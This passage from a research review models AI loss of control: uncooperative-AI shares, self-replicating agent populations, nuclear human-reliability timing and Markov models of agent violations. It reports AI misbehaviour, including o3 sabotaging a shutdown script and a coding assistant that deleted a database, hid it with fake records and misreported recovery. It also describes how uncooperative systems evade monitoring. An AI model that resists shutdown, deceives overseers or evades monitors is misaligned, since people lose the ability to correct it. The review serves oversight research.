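Fu  = (1 − O)(L + ku·u)
F   = c + h + ku·u − δ·O·(L + ku·u)

b'  = Fm/F − ρb − b          misbehavior found but not fixed
s'  = ρb − s                 misbehavior fixed
e'  = Fe/F − e               ways to escape monitoring
h'  = −h
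O   = s / (b + s + e)
Fm  = m (c + h)
Fe  = c0·F + a·m·u
```

New uncooperative work comes from leakage, L, which cooperative systems and people produce by accident, and from uncooperative work reproducing itself, ku·u. Developers have learned to catch a fraction O of both, so 1 − O gets through. They throw away a fraction δ of what they catch and turn the rest into cooperative work. F is all new production, and γ sets how fast the existing mix shifts toward the mix in new production.

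In the lower block, m is the productivity of monitoring work, ρ is the rate at which developers fix the problems they find, and a is how much better a unit of uncooperative labor is at evasion than a unit of cooperative labor is at monitoring. The term c0·F adds new blind spots as AI systems grow more complex, even if no system hides anything. The model has feedback because more uncooperative work means more evasion, which lowers O and lets more uncooperative work through.

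EleutherAI took some inputs from published measurements and others from judgment:

| Input | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior observed today | 2.5% | OpenAI's monitors, which reported deception in 4.8% down to 1.6% of cases across models; Google DeepMind's simulated tasks, in which Gemini models committed sabotage 2–3% of the time |
| Share of misbehavior that developers detect | 50% | Experiments in which monitors caught 30–90% of hidden side tasks; the roughly 43% of cyber intrusions that organizations detect themselves |
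| Uncooperative share today (u) | 5% | 2.5% ÷ 50% |
| Fix rate (ρ) | 1.27 | Scores for known misbehavior in five Anthropic reports, which halve about every 4 months |
| Leakage (kc and kh) | 6.2% | Worked back from the 5%, assuming that share is steady |
| Evasion against monitoring (a) | 2 | Judgment |
| Self-reproduction (ku) | 1, on a par with cooperative work | Judgment |

With these values, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. At that point, for every 100 units of AI labor, leakage adds 4.7 units of uncooperative work and reproduction adds 25. Developers catch about 19% of that uncooperative work, leaving 24 of the 96 units produced, so the share stays at 25%.

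The plateau disappears if uncooperative work reproduces itself even about 4% more effectively than cooperative work, and the share then climbs to 100%. EleutherAI finds that halving the leakage, or roughly tripling the effort on monitoring, would keep the share below 10%, its somewhat arbitrary threshold for high risk. Fixing known problems faster has less effect. Developers would have to fix them at about six times the current rate to get the share below 10%, and no rate would get it below about 8%, because they can fix only the problems they have found.

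EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven inputs drawn at random, and 35% of the runs stayed below 10%. This figure depends heavily on the range chosen for self-reproduction, 0.85 to 1.35. With every other input at its central value, takeover follows for any value above about 1.04, which is some 60% of the range. So the 35% mainly reflects what EleutherAI considers plausible, and a reader who thinks uncooperative systems are at a disadvantage would get a much more optimistic figure from the same equations.

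Evidence on this input is thin. EleutherAI points to research on how AI models pass traits to later models through training, but says a single rate of self-reproduction remains hard to estimate. AI systems could also reproduce by copying themselves. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can now do this in tests. It cites the UK AI Security Institute, whose tests showed the capability rising from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts.

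Time in the model is measured by growth in AI labor instead of in days. EleutherAI shows that the speed of AI progress then cancels out of the equations, so fast and slow takeoffs end with the same uncooperative share. This holds only if monitoring and repairs speed up along with AI progress. The fix rate of 1.27 is the time AI labor takes to double, about 5 months, divided by the 4 months needed to halve a known problem. If AI labor doubled every 2.5 months and repairs still took 4, the fix rate would be half as large, and the share would rise to 100% instead of stopping at 25%. EleutherAI acknowledges a related problem, that developers may replace old models at a human pace.

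EleutherAI lists many other weaknesses. The model treats all of today's observed misbehavior as self-propagating, although not all of it is. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The model also keeps leakage constant, even though more ambitious AI systems may misbehave more often, and it assumes that developers never respond to bad news by spending more on safety. The equations are least reliable when the uncooperative share exceeds 10%, because a group that large might attack the cooperative one instead of just hiding from it. The 25% figure is therefore a warning that the share may leave the safe range, not a forecast of where it would stop. The model also contains no event that corresponds to losing control.

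### An early-warning system

EleutherAI offers the model as a proof of concept for an early-warning system, which it does not claim to have built. The system would have three zones. In the green zone, the share of uncooperative systems is low and measurements are reliable. The orange zone is a buffer where risk is still low but developers have to act to get back to green. In the red zone, the share is too high or the measurements are no longer reliable. The system would only have to give warning before a drift from green to red was complete, because it would be unreliable once uncooperative systems were strong enough to corrupt it.

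In the model, high observed misbehavior is a usable warning sign, but low observed misbehavior never proves that a run will end well. When AI labor has just caught up with human labor, 60% of runs with observed misbehavior no higher than today's end well, compared with 29% of runs where it is higher. When AI labor is five times human labor, the figures are 79% and 22%. Yet for every run that ends well, there is one that ends badly while its observed misbehavior stays within two percentage points of the good run's.

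A sudden change is easier to detect than a slow one. EleutherAI tested this by raising leakage to 90% to imitate *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company's AI abruptly turns against its overseers. Observed misbehavior jumped because the new uncooperative systems needed time to develop ways of hiding. The warning would be hard to act on, however, because holding the uncooperative share to just over 10% at that level of leakage took a thirtyfold improvement in both monitoring and repair.

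The most practical part of the proposal is to audit old models again with new tools. Suppose the first audit of a model finds misbehavior in 2.5% of tasks, and later audits find 3.8%, 4.7% and then 4.9%. If the figure levels off near 5%, the first audit probably caught about half. Developers could then estimate how much of the misbehavior in their newest models they are missing. To make this possible, EleutherAI recommends keeping old models, audit tools and records of the work the models did. The estimate would always arrive late, and it would miss any misbehavior that no later audit finds.

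EleutherAI has checked one prediction, that newer audits find more misbehavior in the same AI model, and Anthropic's reports match it. This is weak support, since almost any risk model in which audits improve predicts the same, and a stricter judge would also raise the scores. A harder objection is that deceptive systems might break the patterns the risk model relies on. EleutherAI's illustrated introduction, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, argues that deception distorts measurements well before it changes how fast uncooperative work spreads. That seems right while such systems are few, which is the only situation the proposal is meant for.

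### A hazard that depends on research

EleutherAI's model gives a share, not a probability of losing control. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a monthly hazard of catastrophic failure or loss of control that depends on how capable AI is (F), how fast it is improving, and how much safety knowledge has built up (S):

```
hazard = [ h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress ] × e^(−S)
```

The feedback is that better AI speeds up AI research, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A pause removes the second term in the brackets, and the first shrinks as safety research continues. With Gan's value of 0.086 units of knowledge a month, a year of research cuts the hazard by about 64%. Over an endless pause, the cumulative hazard levels off at less than 12 months' worth of the starting hazard. This result depends on safety research never running into diminishing returns.

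Gan also argues that a pause might not last because computing power keeps growing during it, so a country that secretly broke the agreement would catch up faster the longer the pause had run. A rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years in, leaving the other side less time to intervene. Under the paper's assumed costs, both countries would find the agreement worthwhile until about month 19.

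The inputs, including the 75% probability of catastrophe without any slowdown, are mostly assumptions or figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan calls the inputs illustrative and also tries 25% for that probability.

### Growing populations of AI agents

The longer a team takes to stop a system that copies itself, the more copies it has to stop. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) treats an agent that can launch other agents as a branching process, a model also used for family trees and epidemics. If each agent makes b attempts to launch another and people or software approve each attempt with probability p, it has b × p children on average. With four attempts and a 20% approval rate, the average is 0.8, and a family (an agent and all its descendants) dies out after an average of five agents, counting the first. At a 30% approval rate, the average is 1.2. About 60% of families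 still die out by chance, but the others grow without limit. When the average is above one child per agent, the effective control is a cap on the total number of agents.

Keeping agents below one child each on average doesn't always prevent growth. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, proves that unauthorized copies can accumulate even if every line of them dies out, as long as a growing authorized population keeps producing new ones. Two groups that would each shrink alone can also grow together. If an agent in either group leaves an average of 0.5 successors in its own group and enables 0.6 in the other, each group would halve every generation alone, but together they grow by 10%. Testing one group at a time would miss this growth. These are mathematical results under stated assumptions, and Cadotte doesn't estimate how often such conditions occur.

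Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents also get better at breaking into computers by working together. N is the number of agents, p(N) is the probability that their joint attempt to gain resources succeeds, κ is the number of agents each existing one adds after a success, μ is the fraction that people shut down or that otherwise drop out during an attempt, and τ is how long an attempt takes:

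```
τ dN/dt = N [ κ p(N) − μ ]
p(N)    = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N / N₀)^(−β)
```

The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ ÷ κ. If the agents worked separately, p would not depend on N, so a group's size would not affect whether it grows. With cooperation, a group grows only above a critical size. In their example, a test group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to grow. If the gain from cooperation, β, is 0.035, this group shrinks, but a group of more than about 463 agents grows, even though its individual agents are no more capable.

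The critical size of 463 is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it to 86, and cutting β to 0.02 raises it to about 5,800. Crawley and Tanaka chose the numbers for illustration and say the model isn't meant for precise predictions. They motivate the shape of p(N) with results on mathematics, software and cyberattack tasks, none of which measured agents adding other agents. OpenAI's published cybersecurity tests used at most 16 agents, while the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. The model also leaves out scarcity and assumes that a large group is no easier to notice than a small one, though being easier to notice would probably slow growth. Crawley and Tanaka recommend testing larger and larger groups in controlled environments and estimating the critical size again for each new model.

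Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, measured how often an agent takes over bad behavior from another, which is one factor in whether such behavior spreads. Agents either started each of 20 tasks themselves or inherited it partway through, with a record of unsafe work that a modified model had written. They caused harm in 0–5% of the tasks they started and 40–95% of those they inherited. If each affected agent passed its behavior on and none recovered, the behavior would spread at the 40% rate only if each affected agent reached more than 2.5 others on average. At the 95% rate, just over one would be enough. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether agents do pass the behavior on, and they write that the experiment does not demonstrate a cascade.

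None of these population models uses a measured growth rate, and the rate at which people remove agents is as uncertain as the rate at which agents multiply. The removal rate also strongly affects the critical size. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, removing a quarter more agents during each attempt would raise the critical size from 463 to about 2,900.

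## How long people take to notice and act

Every time-dependent model needs a number for how long people take to notice a problem and act on it. The 3⅓ days used in the example is made up. Nuclear engineers estimate this time using human reliability analysis, the part of probabilistic risk assessment that covers what people might fail to do.

### Time needed and time available

The basic rule is that an intervention fails when people need more time than they have. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, call the two quantities "time required" and "time available", where the available time runs out when the undesired consequences begin. Both vary from case to case, so the chance of being too late is a probability:

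```
P(too late) = P(time needed > time available)
```

This is the same race between escalation and interruption as in a semi-Markov model. Suppose a security team needs 40 minutes on average to cut off an AI system, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and has exactly 60 minutes to do it. If the times follow a normal distribution, the team is late about 2% of the time. If the time available also varies, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the team is late 13% of the time, although both averages are unchanged. If the system then becomes twice as fast, the time available halves to 30 minutes on average, and the team is late 79% of the time.

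An analyst who compared only the averages, 40 minutes and 60, would conclude that the team always succeeds. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that analysts typically use a single value for the time needed, such as the average or the 95th percentile, which can hide the risk from differences between crews.

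People who have enough time can still fail by misreading an alarm or revoking the wrong account, so the NRC calculates the probability of running out of time separately from the probability of a mistake. If the team above is late 13% of the time and makes a serious mistake in 5% of the cases where it is on time, it fails about 18% of the time overall. People in a hurry make more mistakes, and an analyst has to allow for that when estimating the probability of a mistake.

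### Where the estimates come from

Analysts estimate the time needed by walking through the task with the people who would do it, looking up times from training exercises, and interviewing experienced operators. They can usually work out the time available from physics. For example, a reactor code can calculate when the core will overheat. In one NRC example, set in a confined space, the time available is 60 seconds.

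Analysts use expert judgment to fill the gaps. Coles and colleagues ran a two-and-a-half-hour workshop for the NRC on how to estimate the two times, with four NRC specialists in human reliability and two risk analysts from industry. The organizers asked for experience and good practice, not numbers, so the workshop is useful as a guide to method but provides no response times.

Simulator studies come closer to measuring how long people take. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports on two, an international study with fourteen crews and a US study with four. In both, real control-room crews handled simulated accidents. The shortest deadline was one minute, to stop the reactor's coolant pumps once the crew knew that the pump seals had lost their cooling. The longest was two or three hours, to isolate a burst steam generator tube.

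One US nuclear plant scenario resembles an AI system that interferes with its own monitoring. Two minutes in, the pumps that feed water to the steam generators stop. Three of the four backup pumps start and then fail. The fourth appears to deliver full flow, but a valve in the wrong position blocks the water. Nothing in the control room shows the valve's position. The crew has to work out that the flow reading is false and switch to an emergency way of cooling the reactor. They have 45 minutes to do this if they shut the reactor down by hand, but only 13 if they wait for the automatic shutdown, which comes within about a minute. The time available therefore depends on what the crew did earlier, which a model with a fixed deadline would leave out.

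The international study included a harder version of a similar accident, in which two of three water gauges were stuck just above 12% when the true level was zero. The written procedure was to start emergency cooling below 12%, so a crew that followed it literally would never have started. Yet in each of 10 runs of this version, the crew met at least one of two deadlines, the original one and a second one 25 minutes after the generators ran dry.

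Zero failures in 10 runs is weak evidence, because the plausible range for the failure probability still covered about three orders of magnitude and the researchers could rule out only values above roughly 0.1. They warn against using such figures directly in a risk assessment. They also found that many crews that missed a deadline later did the task and brought the accident under control, so the number of failures depends on how the researchers defined failure.

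Crews' response times are more informative than a count of failures. If ten crews all beat a 60-minute deadline, a table of failures shows no difference between them. But if five took 20 minutes and five took 55, half of them would fail in a slightly faster accident. The crews in these studies varied widely. Small differences in their first actions changed the state of the plant and the timing of later alarms, and crews also divided work and shared information differently.

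### The last useful moment to notice

Guards at nuclear sites face the same race against thieves, and they plan for it by working backward from the thieves' escape. Suppose thieves need 60 seconds to cut through a container's tie-downs, 10 to leave by an emergency exit, 30 to cross open ground and 10 to climb the fence, while guards need 100 seconds to arrive. An alarm when the thieves start cutting leaves the guards 110 seconds, which is enough. An alarm when they finish cutting leaves only 50. *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, a training course from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calls the start of the cutting the critical detection point. Sensors beyond that point can help guards learn what happened, but they detect the thieves too late for guards to stop them.

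In the course, analysts rate four things at each step of a theft: whether the site detects the thieves, whether somebody correctly judges the alarm to be real, whether guards arrive in time, and whether the guards win. Each step gets the lowest of its four ratings. The site gets the rating of its best step, because stopping the thieves once is enough.

In one of the course's worked examples, good sensors do little because they detect the thieves too late. The thieves need 155 seconds in all, and the guards need 140. The door alarms are very likely to go off, but once the thieves are through the first door, they need only 100 more seconds, and there are no cameras to confirm that the alarm is real. The site's rating is very low. It rises to very high when the analysts add cameras, a second alarmed door and restraints on the containers, though the guards are no faster. In the course's calculation,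 the second door adds nothing to the time left after the thieves get inside, so all the useful added delay comes from the restraints, which add 60 seconds after the alarm sounds.

The same reasoning applies to AI systems. A delay helps only if it comes after the point where people are likely to notice. For example, a waiting period before an agent can create new accounts helps more if an alert goes out when the agent requests an account than if it goes out once the account exists. Carlucci and colleagues' case study included a monitoring lag of 30 minutes, so any escalation that takes less than 30 minutes has no critical detection point.

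The course treats nonviolent insiders differently. It assumes they stop when confronted, so analysts rate only detection and judgment and ignore the guards. The agent in the "continue" incident behaved this way, stopping when the researcher told it to. An AI system that resists is more like the armed thieves, because people then also have to defeat it. Some models have resisted in tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) cites 2025 experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, although clearer instructions reduced this.

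In the day-by-day version of the invented example, people lose control on day 15 and a slow response takes 6 days, so a slow response to the day 12 review comes too late. Moving that review to day 8 would lower the risk from 0.093 to 0.064, if it were as likely as it was on day 12 to catch what the day 7 review had missed.

### Why repeated reviews are not independent

That condition is doubtful because a person who is misled by something in the logs one day will probably be misled by it again when they read the same logs the next day.

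The standard treatment of this problem comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann developed in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. THERP has five levels of dependence between one task and the next, and analysts pick a level by judging how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Each level has a formula for the probability that people fail at a task given that they failed at the one before, where *k* is the probability of failing at the task on its own. The table applies the formulas to three reviews, each of which would miss with probability 0.4 on its own.

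| Dependence | Formula | Miss after a miss | All three miss | Loss of control, day-by-day example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.093 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) ÷ 20 | 0.43 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) ÷ 7 | 0.49 | 0.094 | 0.124 |
| High | (1 + k) ÷ 2 | 0.70 | 0.196 | 0.221 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The last column includes the cases where the third review works but the response comes too late.

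Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas are one formula with different weights. The probability of a second failure is a weighted average of *k* and 1, where 1 gets a weight of 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%.

Dependence between reviews matters most when each review is good. At a miss rate of 0.4, high dependence roughly triples the chance that all three reviews miss. At a miss rate of 0.01, it raises that chance from one in a million for independent reviews to about one in 400. A company with good reviews would gain far more from making them different from one another than from making each a little better.

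An example in the NRC's October 1980 draft of the handbook shows how a shared cause can make several errors much more likely to occur together. A technician calibrates three instruments with the same test equipment. If each calibration independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. But the technician may set up the test equipment incorrectly, and the draft puts the chance of that at 1% too. Half of those setup errors are small, and when the first two instruments then seem to need the same adjustment, the technician fails to become suspicious one time in ten. The draft's full probability tree gives about a 1 in 2,000 chance that all three are wrong, some 500 times the independent figure.

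Dependence between steps can also help when every step has to work. If one person must notice a problem, another approve a response and a third revoke access, the whole chain is slightly more likely to succeed when their successes are positively correlated.

### Where the THERP weights come from

Yang and Park write that the THERP weights have no documented technical basis, though the 1980 draft does justify them on grounds of plausibility rather than data. The handbook's developers first tried spacing the levels evenly on a logarithmic scale. For two tasks that each fail 3 times in 1,000, low dependence then gave a joint failure probability of about 0.00004, which they considered too small to be realistic for people. Next they tried spacing the levels evenly between *k* and 1, but that put low dependence at about 0.25 for any rare failure, which was too big a jump from independence. They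 settled on 5%, 15% and 50% as interim values and doubted that anyone would ever fully solve the problem. Engineers have used those values for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park have begun to replace assumed dependence weights with measurements. They studied student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor from 2% to 50%. For each pair of consecutive actions, they calculate the weight from how often students failed at the first action and how often they failed at both. The eight pairs they list have weights from 20% to 100%, compared with the 5% that THERP assigns to low dependence. If three reviews each have a 0.4 probability of missing a problem, a weight of 20% gives a 0.108 chance that all three miss it.

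These weights are not yet very reliable. Each is based on one or two students, out of 12 to 16, who failed at both actions, and one of the 100% figures comes from a single student. All eight pairs had at least one student who failed at both actions, so the list leaves out pairs with no sign of dependence. Students also fail more often than professionals, who made too few errors on the simulator to analyze. Yang and Park call the work preliminary.

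Working in a different part of the control interface lowered the dependence weight by about 26 percentage points, while doing a different kind of mental work raised it by about 28. The increase may occur because diagnosing a problem and then acting on the diagnosis are one task. If that holds for AI oversight, a team that checks billing records after checking access logs gains some independence, but a team that acts on its own earlier diagnosis does not.

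Dependence also affects the plan to move the last review from day 12 to day 8. If the day 7 and day 8 reviews were highly dependent, the move would raise the risk from 0.093 to 0.112. It lowers the risk only if the dependence weight is below about 30%. Reviews have to come early enough to leave time for a response and far enough apart to limit dependence, and a company that responds slowly may not be able to do both.

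A more important limitation for AI is that THERP's formulas account only for the previous task, so a third review is no more likely to fail after two misses than after one. Suppose that an AI system leaves no trace in the logs in 30% of cases, and that each review misses one time in seven in the other 70%. Each review then misses 40% of the time overall. The chance that all three miss is about 30%, and it stays there even with a hundred reviews. Under THERP's high dependence, by contrast, the chance that every review misses falls below 2% after ten reviews. An analyst who expects an AI system to hide should model the hidden cases separately instead of choosing a THERP dependence level.

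The NRC's newer dependence model, published in 2021, moves in this direction. The analyst asks how the first failure changes the situation in which people perform later actions, instead of assigning a level. That question fits a missed review well, because the miss may have given the system four more days to alter the logs.

### What network intrusions can add

In computer security, people regularly have to detect and stop intelligent opponents who are trying to stay hidden. Security companies publish two relevant measures each year. Dwell time, typically days, is the time from an intruder's first entry until somebody notices. Breakout time, typically minutes, is the time from the intruder's first foothold until they reach another computer in the same network.

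If an intruder takes an hour on average to spread and defenders take ten days on average to notice, and both hazards are constant, the intruder spreads before being noticed more than 99% of the time. In a staged model of such a network, nearly all the protection would therefore have to come from later stages.

The best-known reports come from companies that sell security services, such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike, and alarming numbers help them sell those services. Their figures may still be accurate for the intrusions they learn about from their own customers and investigations, but those intrusions are not a random sample.

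Dwell time and breakout time are also biased measures. Dwell time can be measured only if someone eventually finds the intruder, so the statistics leave out the best-hidden cases. Criminals who demand a ransom end the dwell time on purpose, so a falling average can reflect faster criminals instead of better defenders. Breakout time covers only intruders who managed to spread, so using a published breakout time as the average time to escalate would overstate the intruder's speed.

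### Whether these figures carry over to AI

The structure of the reactor and burglary models carries over to AI better than their numbers do. With AI too, overseers are in a race against the system, noticing a problem after a certain point is too late to help, and reviews by the same people share blind spots.

The nuclear numbers are for people working in unusually good conditions. Control-room crews train for particular accidents, sit in front of the instruments all day and follow written procedures that say when to act. A company's staff may be asleep when an AI system gains unapproved access, and may have no agreed rule for what counts as an emergency. The time available is also harder to estimate, because an AI agent's speed depends on the model, the hardware and the number of copies, which all keep changing, whereas physics fixes the rate at which a steam generator boils dry.

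The bigger difference is that an AI system could try to mislead its overseers, which a reactor can't do to its crew. In the simulator studies, the experimenters chose which gauges would fail. A capable AI system could choose for itself, and would choose the ones its overseers rely on. Intrusion data are closer because network intruders do hide. But those intruders mostly have to break in, whereas an AI agent often starts inside with legitimate access and a reason to be there, like the insider in the Oak Ridge course. In that course's example, a plant worker takes material from a storage room during a break and carries it out with a genuine sample. Requiring a second person in the room and having a separate group carry samples raises the site's protection from low to very high, without anyone having to respond faster.

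Companies can also use AI to monitor AI, which could cut the time to notice a problem from days to seconds. People would still take as long to decide what to do, unless they let the monitor act alone. If the monitor is closely related to the system it watches, the two may miss the same problems, and an analyst would have reason to assume high dependence between their failures.

The probability of noticing shouldn't stay constant, whatever starting value an analyst chooses. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems, but that their ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with what the systems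 can do. In the day-by-day example, if a new model lowered the chance of noticing at each review from 0.6 to 0.5, the risk would rise from 0.093 to about 0.16 with the same staff and schedule.

### Warning levels

Several groups have proposed deciding in advance what counts as a warning and how to respond, so that people need less time to notice and act. IST's February 2026 report borrows from military intelligence, whose Cold War analysts listed signs that an attack was coming. It distinguishes indicators, which are things to watch for, from indications, which are evidence that those things are happening. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift in behavior. The warning level depends on how widely people have seen them.

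| Level | Name | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | No signs anywhere |
| 1 | Low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same sign |
| 3 | High | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more signs together |
| 4 | Severe | Widespread incidents; three or more signs in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
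| 5 | Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring at scale |

IST takes no position on the current level, which is hard to determine because its wording doesn't make clear whether a level requires all of its conditions or just some. One of its cases is the coding assistant that wiped a production database in 2025. The assistant also created more than 4,000 fake user records, which hid the deletion, and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data, which delayed the recovery. IST links this behavior to three indicators: deception, self-preservation and scheming. Because the case also involved concealment and measurable harm, it belongs at level 4 on a loose reading. But IST also describes the incident as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2.

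The levels also measure how much evidence has built up across the field, not how much time is left in a particular incident. One fast system could go from no visible signs to an emergency without passing through the levels between. IST acknowledges that at the higher levels the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. An analyst could treat the levels as states in a Markov model, but would need transition rates, which IST doesn't provide. The levels are probably more useful to governments deciding when to prepare than to a security team deciding when to shut a system down.

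### Response ladders

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (May 2026) covers what to do once a system is out of control, which is where IST's levels stop. It sorts containment into three classes by how much infrastructure people have to disrupt. Class 0 stays within a single data center, for example by isolating one system. Class 1 shuts down groups of computers or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could affect billions of people, so it only makes sense if the alternative is worse.

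The paper proposes circuit breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for anyone to follow. The breakers trip automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. If a system is working against people, the paper instead proposes an escalating series of deliberate steps, each of which needs approval from a higher authority and stays in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

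A circuit breaker removes human decision time but causes false alarms. If a company expects real unapproved access once every two years and its breaker trips by mistake once a month, it will see 24 false trips for every real one, which staff will tolerate only if resetting is quick and easy. With the ladder, by contrast, people need higher approval to act on more dangerous systems, so they take longer to act when they are likely to have the least time. The paper concedes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and that people may not quickly gain the confidence needed for a Class 2 shutdown. It suggests that operators may need standing instructions for when nobody can reach the people in charge. It doesn't cover detection, so it doesn't estimate how soon people would notice a loss of control.

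The paper also argues that containing a system isn't enough, because the incident resumes where it stopped if people restore the network before removing the system. This kind of relapse raised the risk from 0.10 to 0.18 in the Markov version of the invented example.

Before anyone can escalate a response, someone has to decide that an incident has begun. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among companies' safety frameworks on how to escalate a concern. They also found that detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects the risk,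 and recommend fixed escalation procedures, regular exercises and possibly mandatory incident reporting.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had made similar proposals to the US government in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. In their scenario, worried employees at an AI company can see the danger but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. That delay counts toward the time needed to notice and act, and no monitoring tool would shorten it. The paper suggests a hotline with trained staff, government auditors inside the companies, triggers agreed in advance, and drills.

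Drills would also produce data the models lack. IST has run two tabletop exercises on AI crises and found that people knew too little about what a loss of control would involve. A company could go further by planting a realistic sign of unapproved access, without telling the security team, and recording when somebody notices, when somebody decides what to do, and when the access ends. Ten such drills, like ten simulator runs, would not establish a failure probability, but they would show how widely response times vary and which of the three steps takes longest.

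## Experiments that fit time-dependent models to AI agents

Researchers can run an AI agent thousands of times in a simulated workplace and record every step, which is faster than running drills with people. Several groups have used such runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one condition to a worse one. Their experiments cover early stages, such as sending out private data, ignoring a limit or cheating on a test, which happen often enough for researchers to count them. None involved a real loss of control.

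### A transition matrix from recorded runs

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) fitted an absorbing Markov chain to sequences of steps that each look harmless but together break a rule. In the paper's example, an agent is asked to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. It reads customer emails, saves what it needs, and sends a summary that still contains personal details.

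The researchers wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet attempted each task 5 to 10 times in a simulated environment. The 357 recorded runs averaged 8.3 steps.

Each step gets a rating for the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve rules turn these ratings into one of five risk levels. For example, an agent that has read a password is at the elevated level, and one that has also run code is at the critical level. An agent commits a violation if it accesses sensitive data and then sends something over the network that it can't take back.

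Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 of the runs to estimate the matrix, counting 2,375 transitions:

| Now at | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mild** | 0 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| **Elevated** | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| **Critical** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| **Violated** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the risk over several steps. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, 24% within two steps, 32% within three, 39% within four and 45% within five. The published five-step figure is 46.3%, and rounding in the printed matrix is enough to explain the gap.

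In the matrix, an agent at the critical level has only a 30% chance of a violation within five steps, which is lower than the chance at the mild level. This happens because the matrix combines very different tasks.

### Differences between task types

| Task type | Runs | Runs with a violation | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85% from mild, 97% from elevated |
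| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56–67% from any level |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Under 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Under 5% from any level |

Communication tasks produced many of the mild steps and always ended in a violation, so they raised the risk for the mild level as a whole. The critical steps came from all four task types.

Dhodapkar and Pishori call a level a "point of no return" if the chance of a violation within five steps is above 85%. The name is too strong, because the figure assumes nobody intervenes. The low rates are also uncertain. There were two violations in 67 debugging runs, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 10%.

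Combining tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one. An 85% chance of a violation over five steps corresponds to about 32% a step, and a 5% chance to about 1% a step. Suppose 100 runs have the higher hazard and 100 have the lower. At the first step, 16% of all runs end in a violation. By the sixth step, most of the risky runs have ended, and the rate among all remaining runs is about 5%. An analyst who saw only the combined figures might conclude that agents become safer the longer they work, although the hazard never changed for any task.

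*Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that this problem affects estimates of how often agents fail at long tasks. In its simulated data, every task has a constant hazard of failure, but the usual fitted curve shows the hazard falling steeply.

The paper's solution is to compare pairs of runs of the same task. Suppose half of all runs succeed. Both runs in a pair will succeed 25% of the time if every task is equally hard, but 50% of the time if each task is either always solved or never solved. The agreement between runs therefore shows how much the tasks differ, which lets the analyst separate those differences from a change in the hazard. On data from the evaluator METR, the method found no sign of a falling hazard for five frontier models and some sign of a rising one, though this depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. Dhodapkar and Pishori ran each task several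 times, so a similar check should be possible on their runs.

### Whether every agent eventually violates

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if nobody supervises it. This follows from the design of the model, whose only absorbing state is "violated". The ratings for data and tools cannot fall, the matrix has no transition to a lower level, and there is no state for finishing the task.

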